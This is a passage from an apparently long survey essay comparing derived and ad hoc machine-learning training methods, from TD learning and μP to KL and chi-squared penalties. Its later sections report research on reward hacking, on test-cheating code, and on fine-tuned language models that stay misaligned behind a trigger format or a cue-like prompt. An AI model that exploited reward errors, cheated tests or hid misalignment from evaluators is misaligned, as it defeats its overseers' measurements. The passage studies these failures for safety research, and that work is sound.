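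Semi-gradient updates can diverge. Suppose state A has value w, state B has value 2w, every reward is 0 and γ is 0.99, so the correct w is 0. A step from A to B gives δ = 1.98w − w = 0.98w. With α = 0.1, this raises w by 9.8 percent. If the agent then goes from B to the end of the episode, δ is −2w, and the second update lowers w by about 40 percent, more than offsetting the first. But if the data contain only steps from A to B, w grows more than 100-fold in 50 updates. Data can be this lopsided in off-policy learning, where the experience comes from a different policy than the one the agent is evaluating. Leemon Baird described this kind of divergence in 1995.

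In 2009 Richard Sutton and colleagues derived gradient TD methods, which converge in such cases. They minimise a stated objective, roughly the squared average of δ, counting only the part that the model's features can represent. Calculating the gradient of a squared average directly would take two independent samples of what happens after the same state, which an agent rarely has. Gradient TD methods avoid this by training a second function, h(s), to predict δ. One of them, TDC, uses the update

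w ← w + α[δ∇v(s) − γh(s)∇v(s′)]

The first term is the ordinary TD update, and the second corrects it. In the example, once h has learned to predict δ, the bracket equals 0.98w − 0.99 × 0.98w × 2, or −0.96w, so each update shrinks w by 9.6 percent instead of increasing it by 9.8 percent. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that gradient TD methods remain stable off-policy when the value function is linear in its features.

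### Target networks

Deep reinforcement learning used a different remedy. DQN's designers calculated the value of the next state with a second copy of the network, called a target network. They updated this copy only occasionally, so the target stayed fixed between updates. They had no proof that this would work with neural networks.

About a decade later, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) offered an explanation in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. They found that target networks help when the step size doesn't shrink towards zero, as it often doesn't in practice. For example, suppose B's value is −w instead of 2w, γ is 0.9 and α is 1.2. An ordinary TD update turns w into −1.28w, so w alternates in sign and grows in magnitude. With a target network that holds an old value w̄, repeated updates bring w to −0.9w̄, so the magnitude of w falls by 10 percent between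 refreshes. Ordinary TD would also converge if α were below about 1.05, which is why target networks make no difference in the long run if the step size keeps shrinking.

A target network doesn't fix the original example. There, w moves towards 1.98w̄, so it nearly doubles between refreshes if the copy w̄ stays fixed for long enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about linear value functions trained on off-policy data. Fellows and colleagues could guarantee convergence with neural networks only under further conditions, though they showed that a suitable penalty on the parameters can satisfy the main one.

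The theory is still incomplete. In *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) proved that a linear version of DQN's learning rule converges if its dynamics meet certain conditions and the agent refreshes its target network rarely enough. In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) proved convergence without a target network for extremely wide two-layer networks. Their proof requires noise and regularisation strong enough to outweigh the target's movement, and these also bias the learned values. Practitioners had relied on semi-gradient updates for years before either result.

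### Attempts to revive gradient TD

People neglected gradient TD partly because its best guarantees were for linear value functions. The 2009 extension to neural networks needed second-order information, and researchers removed this requirement only in 2022. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues then used gradient TD to train the value network in PPO (*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, 2025). With 30 runs per robot, their version, Gradient PPO, clearly beat PPO on two of four simulated robots and roughly matched it on the other two. But they tuned Gradient PPO and used common default settings for PPO, which may explain part of the lead.

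Their comparison of gradient TD variants is more direct evidence against following the derivation closely, since the methods further from it worked better, as with K-FAC and the natural gradient. GTD2 follows the exact gradient of the objective. TDC replaces part of that gradient with a sampled estimate, and TDRC also pulls h towards zero, which moves the method back towards ordinary TD. TDRC worked best and GTD2 worst, although nobody has proved that TDC or TDRC converges with neural networks.

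A later study, *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026), suggests that the optimiser caused much of the gap between gradient TD and ordinary TD. Elelimy and White studied agents that learn from each experience once and then discard it. These agents keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of how each parameter affected recent predictions, so that one reward can correct many earlier estimates. Elelimy and White proved that a changing step size has to be included in the trace, and that Adam's step size can't be included exactly because it depends on errors that haven't happened yet.

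They derived an optimiser called FSD that avoids the problem. Like the natural gradient, it measures the size of a step by how much the step changes the network's outputs. With FSD, ordinary TD did at least as well as gradient TD on all seven simulated robots, and the two performed similarly on five small video games. FSD also beat SGD and Adam on every robot except Hopper, where it tied with SGD. On Humanoid, the agents trained with SGD and Adam didn't learn at all.

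The improvement in robustness here therefore came from the derivation of the optimiser, not of the value update. FSD is still partly ad hoc. In its derivation, the divisor is an average of squared slopes, but Elelimy and White used the square root of that average, as RMSProp and Adam do.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Agents learn slowly when rewards are rare, so designers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These bonuses can change what the agent learns to do. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It received a bonus for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

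Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal, and adds this bonus to each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof takes only a few lines. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

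Every potential cancels except the first and last. If the episode never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

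Suppose state A has a potential of 0, state B has a potential of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going from A to B earns a bonus of 9. Returning to A on the next step brings a penalty of 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the round trip earns no net bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved that every other bonus of this general type could change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment works therefore can't be sure that such a bonus will leave the best policy unchanged.

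The guarantee is unusually robust because designers can make its assumptions true. It also holds when a network is too small to represent the best policy overall, because every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy the network can represent stays the same. DPO's equivalence, by contrast, fails when the model can't represent the ideal policy.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. A good potential helped in Ng and colleagues' small grid worlds, but a misleading one can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time. Eric Wiewiora showed why in 2003 by proving that, for agents that store their values in a table, shaping has the same effect as starting the values at Φ, so it helps only if Φ is a good first guess. A neural network may also end training with a different policy, because the bonuses change the course of its training.

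Implementation details can also break the guarantee. Suppose a program cuts episodes off after 10 steps without setting the final potential to zero. With γ = 0.99, an agent in a state with a potential of 10 at the cut-off keeps an extra 9.0 points, while one in a state with a potential of 0 keeps none. The best policy may then be to wait near the goal until time runs out.

### The scaling argument for maximal update parameterisation

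Companies can't afford to try many learning rates on their largest models, but copying a learning rate tuned on a small model to a much wider one may make training go badly or diverge. Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that the best setting for a narrow network also suits a wide one.

In a layer with n inputs, each input is multiplied by a weight, and each output is the sum of the n products. The weights start out random, so positive and negative products largely cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Initial weights of typical size 1/√n therefore keep the outputs the same size regardless of the layer's width.

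Training changes the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate η per step. If each input has size 1, an output of a layer of width n can therefore move by about nη. With η = 0.001, the output can move by about 0.26 at a width of 256 and 8.2 at a width of 8,192. The wider network needs a learning rate 32 times smaller to keep the change the same.

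This rule applies to the hidden layers. The embedding layer only looks up stored vectors. Its outputs aren't sums over the width, so its learning rate should stay fixed. The output layer follows the same learning rate rule as the hidden layers, but μP also makes its initial weights smaller. In attention layers, where the model compares pairs of vectors, μP divides the scores by the vectors' dimension d instead of √d, because training tends to align the vectors.

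### The original test

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) first checked the prediction on small image networks with widths from 256 to 8,192. Over this range, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of 10 with the usual rules but stayed nearly constant with μP.

The fairest test of μP's practical benefit was on German-to-English translation, because it gave μP and direct tuning the same amount of computation. For direct tuning, that budget allowed 5 combinations of settings on the full model, which had 40 million parameters. For μP, it allowed 64 combinations on a model a quarter as wide, with the best then copied to the full model. Each search was repeated 25 times. The median score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with μP and 35.00 with direct tuning. The difference was larger at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62.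 Copying settings from the smaller model without μP made training diverge.

The largest test of μP used a 40-million-parameter model to choose settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The search took 7 percent as much computation as training the large model. The resulting model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. But the baseline used a different type of attention by mistake, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic because training had kept diverging, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from μP.

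Companies quickly took up the idea behind μP. Several open language models use variants of the method, and Meta used a related internal technique for Llama 4. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) later proved, for linear networks only, that the best learning rate transfers.

### Why the prediction works when its assumptions fail

μP assumes that the changes in the weights stay well aligned with the layer's inputs while the weights themselves stay nearly random. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this in language models with up to about 1 billion parameters and found that it holds only briefly at the start of training. One reason is the size of the batches. The theory imagines a network far wider than its batch, but these models had widths in the thousands at most and batches of about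 1 million tokens. The contributions of so many tokens interfere with one another and weaken the alignment.

After this early phase, networks of different widths need updates of the same size relative to their weights, which weight decay provides if set correctly. In AdamW, the weights eventually settle at a size where growth and shrinkage balance. The relative size of each update is then proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. For a network 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16. Kosson and colleagues found that the learning rate transferred poorly when λ stayed the same, which makes relative updates 4 times smaller, but transferred well when λ rose 16-fold, which keeps them the same size.

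The version that works therefore overrides μP's rule for most of training. The rule still makes the start of training gentler, much like a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kosson and colleagues could often replace μP's learning rate scaling with an extra exponential warm-up, but lengthening the usual linear warm-up wasn't enough.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which of μP's rules matter. Their baseline already lowered every layer's learning rate in proportion to width, which left four differences from μP. They tried all 16 combinations of these differences on language models with widths from 128 to 2,048. Most of the benefit came from not lowering the embedding layer's learning rate. With that one change, the baseline's hyperparameters transferred across widths about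 as well as full μP's. Lowering the embedding layer's learning rate made training unstable near the best learning rate. They ran each setting only once, and their largest models had about 1 billion parameters.

This result supports the scaling argument more than it may seem to, because Kalra and Barkeshli's improved baseline sets learning rates according to that argument. It lowers the learning rate in layers that sum over the width and leaves it unchanged in the embedding layer, which doesn't sum over the width. The parts that contributed little were refinements such as the smaller initial weights in the output layer.

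### Where μP has done badly

The strongest challenge to μP comes from larger models. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared μP with a formula they fitted to experiments on models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters. According to the formula, the best learning rate falls by about 40 percent with 10 times as many parameters, and by about 55 percent with 10 times as much data. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the formula led to clearly better scores than μP on general knowledge tests in English and Chinese.

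In this comparison, an ad hoc formula outperformed μP, a derived rule, at a realistic scale, although the tuning may not have been equal. The formula drew on models of four sizes, while the μP settings came from a search on models of one size. Zhou and colleagues also had to extend μP to longer training, which the original scaling argument doesn't cover. Kalra and Barkeshli found a related weakness. When they increased the data along with the model, the usual way of scaling weight decay made the results more sensitive to learning-rate errors.

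The two studies seem to disagree about the embedding layer. Zhou and colleagues found that giving it a separate learning rate made almost no difference, possibly because their models varied too little in width for a rule about width to have much effect. They kept their models' proportions fixed, so the largest model in their search would have been only about 1.8 times as wide as the smallest, compared with 16 times in Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments.

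Results outside language modelling are also mixed. *LpWM* (2026), a study of models that learn to predict their surroundings, found that the learning rate transferred across widths with occasional exceptions. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a physics study, found clear instability when transferring the learning rate to large networks.

### Do true assumptions and checkable predictions explain the record?

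One hypothesis is that theoretical grounding helps when its assumptions hold in use and it makes a prediction that people can check. Reward shaping fits this hypothesis, since designers can satisfy the assumptions and verify by hand that the shaping terms cancel. AMSGrad is also consistent with it, because its theorem assumes convex losses and it brought no consistent gain on neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex. So is DPPO, since training collapsed when researchers measured changes from a policy other than the one in its bound.

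Several cases don't fit:

- μP's assumptions fail early in training, but its main prediction often holds. Similarly, the theorem about Adam's β₂ gives the right direction for tuning but not a usable threshold.
- The natural gradient lost to K-FAC even when Benzing calculated it exactly.
- IPO needs weaker assumptions than DPO and predicts when training should stop pushing two responses apart, but it rarely beat DPO.
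- With untuned settings, TRPO was more robust than PPO in Tomar and colleagues' long runs, despite its empty guarantee.
- Target networks worked for years without much theory of any kind.

The cases support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a theory's predictions matter more than its assumptions. People can test a prediction and correct it when it fails, as they did by changing how weight decay scales in μP. A false assumption does less damage if someone is checking the result that depends on it. A theorem that predicts only eventual convergence is hard to test, because people stop training long before the limit.

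The prediction also has to concern a problem people actually have. μP addressed the compute needed to tune models too large to tune directly, and no low-compute alternative was in wide use. Gradient TD addressed divergence, which target networks had already made manageable in many tasks. IPO's safeguard had little effect at the best settings. The natural gradient's invariance doesn't by itself make training faster.

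By this standard, predictions about scaling have the best record of the six kinds, though that record rests on few cases and Zhou and colleagues' results count against it. Bounds have been a good guide to what an update should limit, but not to how strict the limit should be. Convergence guarantees have been most useful when they identified a setting to change. Explanations given afterwards are hard to judge unless they lead to something new, as when Crawshaw used the theory of Muon to make it easier to tune.

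### The methods that nobody remembers

All of these cases are methods that people still discuss, which could distort the comparison. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 ad hoc ideas succeed, and 4 percent of 50 derived ones. That gives ten successful ad hoc methods and two derived ones. Someone who studies only the successes may conclude that trial and error works better, although each derived idea was four times as likely to succeed.

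Failures of derived methods are also more likely to be recorded than failures of tricks. A derived method can stay in textbooks because its theorem is interesting, as gradient TD did while few people used it in deep learning, whereas a trick that fails is usually never published. This makes derived methods look worse by comparison. Explanations given afterwards have the opposite effect. Theorists have more reason to explain a popular method than a forgotten one, so a successful trick can acquire a theory and then be mistaken for a success of theory.

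Automated search is one of the few areas where researchers have counted failures. In the search that produced Lion, millions of random programs fell short of AdamW, which gives a rough idea of how rarely blind trial and error succeeds. There is no similar count of derivations that researchers tried and abandoned.

A fairer study would start with every training method published in a given year. Researchers would classify each method's theoretical grounding from its original paper, because later accounts often present an explanation as if it had come before the method. They would do this before looking at how the methods fared, then test them all on new tasks with equal tuning. Wen and colleagues' comparison of eleven optimisers comes closest among the studies here, but it included only fairly well-known optimisers.

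## How much should elegance count when alignment researchers choose a method?

Alignment researchers often have to choose a method before anyone has tested it thoroughly, and an elegant derivation can look like a reason to trust it. A derivation is elegant if it is short, unites ideas that seemed separate and is pleasing to follow. Elegance is different from theoretical grounding. Lion's update rule is short, but it had no theorem behind it at first. TRPO has a theorem but is awkward to program. DPO's derivation is both elegant and exact, but its assumptions don't hold for real language models.

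### Where a sense of beauty comes from

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, McAllister (1996) argued that a scientific community comes to find a property of theories, such as symmetry, beautiful in proportion to the success of past theories that had it. He called this the aesthetic induction. If some property is associated with success, scientists should eventually come to value it this way. But such a property may not exist, and McAllister concluded that the evidence doesn't support the belief, which Einstein seems to have held, that scientists had already found one.

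On this account, taste adapts slowly to new developments. McAllister compared science with architecture, where the first designs to make full use of a new material often strike people as ugly because their taste formed around older materials. Something similar may have happened in machine learning. Researchers who learned the field on convex problems, where a convergence proof is a fairly good guide to performance, had reason to find such proofs beautiful, but AMSGrad's proof brought no consistent gain on neural networks.

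In *Beauty in Machine Learning*, Bloem-Reddy recounts that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder largely blames stagnation in the foundations of physics on an over-emphasis on beauty, particularly the elegance of string theory. Bloem-Reddy concludes more mildly that beauty may help a scientist decide which idea to develop, but it shouldn't be the main justification for a theory, especially when large groups spend years on it.

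Bloem-Reddy thinks the danger in machine learning is different from the one in physics. Physicists can usually test a theory before it affects anyone. Machine learning developers train a system on one dataset, run a few tests and deploy it on the untested assumption that it will behave similarly in use. Beauty influences their choices at this point because they have little else to go on.

A preference for simplicity has some mathematical support. Theorems in statistical learning theory guarantee that, with high probability, a model's error on new data is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the model's complexity. If two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one therefore has the better guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. If deployment differs from training, the error can be arbitrarily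 large, and many of the failures that worry alignment researchers involve such a difference.

### The nonsense equation

Mathematics can impress readers even when it means nothing. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing in a foraging tribe and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. For each group of readers, Eriksson picked one of the two at random and added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

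The meaningless equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average. The effect was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields, such as education. The 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most alignment researchers have technical training, so they would probably see through a meaningless equation. The experiment may be more relevant to officials and funders who have to choose between research programmes without that training. Experts have a harder task, because the mathematics in a machine learning paper is usually meaningful and they have to judge whether its assumptions hold. They can miss even plain errors, such as the one in Adam's convergence proof, which stood for four years.

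### How much evidence elegance provides

Suppose that 20 percent of new training methods work, and that 60 percent of the working methods and 40 percent of the failing ones have an elegant derivation. These figures are invented, but they may be generous to elegance, given how poorly theoretical origins predicted the ranking of DPO's variants. Out of 1,000 methods, 200 work, of which 120 are elegant, and 800 fail, of which 320 are elegant. The chance that an elegant method works is

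120 / (120 + 320) = 27 percent

Elegance has raised the probability that the method works from 20 to 27 percent, but a good experiment can raise it much more. If 80 percent of working methods and 10 percent of failing ones would win a comparison in which both methods are tuned equally, a win raises the probability from 20 to 67 percent.

Elegance is even weaker evidence if elegant papers are easier to publish, because researchers then have a reason to look for a tidy derivation of a method they already have. Suppose they find one for half of the methods that lacked one, whether or not those methods work. Then 160 working methods and 560 failing ones look elegant, and the chance that an elegant method works falls to 22 percent, barely above the base rate.

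If reviewers favor elegance, the elegant methods they publish can be less likely to work than the inelegant ones. In the original example, suppose reviewers accept every elegant method but accept an inelegant one only if it won its comparison. They then publish 440 elegant methods, of which 27 percent work, and 112 inelegant ones, of which 57 percent work. The inelegant methods do better because reviewers selected only those methods by their results.

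Readers can avoid this mistake by also looking at the results of the elegant methods. Among methods that won their comparison, 75 percent of the elegant ones work, compared with 57 percent of the inelegant ones. Elegance is therefore most useful for choosing between methods that have tested about equally well.

### Does alignment need theory more than other fields?

There is a good argument that elegance should count, because tests can miss the failures that matter most. If a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million test conversations without a failure.

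Failures can also be common but hidden from standard tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful replies. Earlier work had shown that training on insecure code alone can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects. With a mixture that was 90 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When instructed to write its answers as a Python string, the model gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time.

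People may also be unable to judge the work of very capable models. If nobody can tell whether a long argument is correct, a test with human judges measures only how convincing the argument is. A theorem about the training method would still apply if its assumptions held.

The argument against giving elegance much weight is that a mathematical guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. In most engineering, a small mistake in the theory causes a small error, but training searches for high scores, so it tends to exploit such mistakes. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of 1,000 possible responses correctly but gives one bad response 10 points too many, which makes it the highest-scoring response. The average error is only 0.01 points, but a policy that maximises the score will write the bad response every time. A guarantee with one false assumption may therefore be least reliable when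 the system optimises hard.

### When the KL penalty fails

The KL penalty in two-stage preference training is a test case for both arguments. It is supposed to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward model.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the KL penalty can fail at this. They treated the measured reward as the sum of a response's true value and the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If errors make the reference policy's rewards heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the limit, even though its responses may be no better than the reference policy's.

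Such a policy writes a response with an enormous reward very occasionally and otherwise behaves normally. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ in a heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in a light-tailed one. A new policy raises this chance to 10/t, which increases the expected reward by about 10 or more in both cases. The KL divergence then depends on t as follows:

| Reward threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
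|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the new probability falls a thousandfold while the logarithm in the KL formula rises only from 16 to 30, so the penalty nearly disappears. In the light-tailed case, the logarithm grows about as fast as the probability falls, so the penalty stays near 10.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

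They then checked which case applies to real reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used the larger reward model to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the random samples was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

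This is evidence against the catastrophic case in those models, but it doesn't show that the KL penalty is safe. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues found that true performance falls if a policy moves too far from its starting point, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because responses with large errors also tend to be bad. They concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked so far.

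Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting the size of the reward, for example by giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This can be harmful in a trading system, because once gains or losses pass the limit, their size no longer affects the reward.

Neither limiting the reward nor adding a KL penalty makes the reward accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training with a KL penalty still maximises the same flawed reward, but over a smaller range of policies. It adds that some large training runs on reasoning tasks have succeeded without one.

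### The chi-squared alternative

Two groups proposed replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, or adding chi-squared to it:

χ²(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

Because chi-squared divergence squares the new probability, it heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses. In the heavy-tailed example, as t grows from 1,000 to a million, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million, while KL falls towards zero. More generally, a policy can't raise the expected reward by more than σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reference policy's rewards.

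This protection assumes that σ is finite. If the chance of a reward above t were 1/t^1.5, σ would be infinite. The chi-squared divergence in the example would then fall from 3.1 to 0.1 as t rose from 1,000 to a million, and the exploit would work again.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a chi-squared penalty from a definition of reward hacking. They assume that the measured reward has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations that a trusted base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the measured reward makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. If both gains are in standard deviations, they proved that

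true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out reward hacking.

The divergence in the theorem compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, while the usual penalty compares only their choices in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

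The table shows four of the five environments in which Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties. Each score is the median true reward from five runs with the best penalty strength, and higher is better. The traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
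| Chi-squared on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |

On the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement came from including the states in the penalty, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. The pandemic simulation showed roughly the same pattern, though chi-squared contributed more there. For a chat model that writes a single response, penalties with and without the states are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence can matter. Chi-squared led KL by 0.13 there, which is less than the spread of 0.27 between KL runs. The derivation led to a useful change, but mainly for agents that act over many steps.

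A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), starts from the same definition as Laidlaw and colleagues but trains against the worst-case reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It reports better worst-case results than their method.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) added chi-squared regularization to DPO by changing one line, as described in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Let z be the new probability of a response divided by its reference probability. DPO's implicit reward is β ln z, and theirs is β(z + ln z). With β = 0.1, if one response keeps its old probability, a response whose reward is higher by 1 becomes about 22,000 times as likely as before under DPO, but only 8.8 times as likely under the new rule. Huang and colleagues proved that their method needs good data only about the policy it is compared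 with, whereas DPO needs data that cover every policy it might learn.

They compared the two methods by training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to a baseline, in percent:

| β | Passes over the data | Chi-squared version | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
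| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The difference isn't significant at the usual settings (first row). The advantage grows with longer training or a weaker penalty, as the theory predicts, so the new method is more robust even though its best score is hardly higher. DPO's collapse at β = 0.005 may also depend on other settings. Both methods used the same learning rate, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that values of β this low were best for DPO on larger models.

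Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the heavy-tailed case. They used Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and a logarithm of chi-squared at order 2. Since ordinary reward models look light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising rewards to a power of 6, 8 or 10. With a power of 8, a reward of 1 stays at 1 and a reward of 2 becomes 256. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards and scored it with a larger reward model. Its scores rose and then collapsed with KL, but rose and levelled off with orders 2 to 10.

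The collapse fits the theory, but the comparison favoured the higher orders. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 for every order, and a higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for the same two policies. The higher orders therefore imposed a penalty at least as strong as KL's, and a larger β might have helped KL too.

A different derivation may offer more in ordinary conditions. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argued that policies often hack a reward by finding sharp peaks in it, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. They penalise the size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models produce discrete tokens. They acknowledged this and tested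 the prediction in real language models, where the size of the gradient was correlated with the reward model's accuracy. Their penalty also did better than a KL penalty on several tasks.

Theory was useful in these cases because it revealed a failure that ordinary tests on today's reward models would have missed. It was less useful for choosing a replacement, because chi-squared has the better guarantee but only a small measured advantage at normal settings on language models.

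### A simple trick with measured benefits

Inoculation prompting has no comparable derivation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) address the problem that training data often teach a bad habit along with a useful skill. They add an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the bad habit, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. The idea is that a model that cheats because the prompt told it to is less likely to learn to cheat in general.

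In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that cheated by passing only the visible test. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although every training example was a cheating solution. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from changing the prompt.

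The method also reduced flattery on mathematics problems, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and abusive language in replies to Reddit posts. The results usually came from at least five training runs. Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that bring out the bad habit before training tend to suppress it better afterwards, which offers a practical way to choose an instruction. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. This way of choosing failed in a fifth test, where no instruction brought out the habit.

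Without a theory, it's hard to know which details matter. On the mathematics problems, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction made it much less effective.

Within a year, Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem. Inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but persisted when the models learned from their own responses or from examples that included reasoning. Those conditions are closer to real use, since Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

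Other work suggests the same conclusion. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version that uses an invented word as the cue at an earlier stage of training. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 21 percent on ordinary prompts to 51 percent when the prompt mentioned quarantine, and to 43 percent when it mentioned a simulation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts are most likely to bring back a bad habit when they put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training, and that similar wording was a poorer predictor. Those experiments covered only two habits in small Qwen2.5 models.

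Inoculation prompting still has better evidence of a practical benefit than the switch from KL to chi-squared, at least on language models with ordinary settings. But its failure is hidden, and hidden failures make people want theory. This one could have been anticipated without a full theorem. The inventors' explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when asked, which implies that the habit is still there and that testers should look for prompts that count as asking.

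### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much more than an informal explanation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

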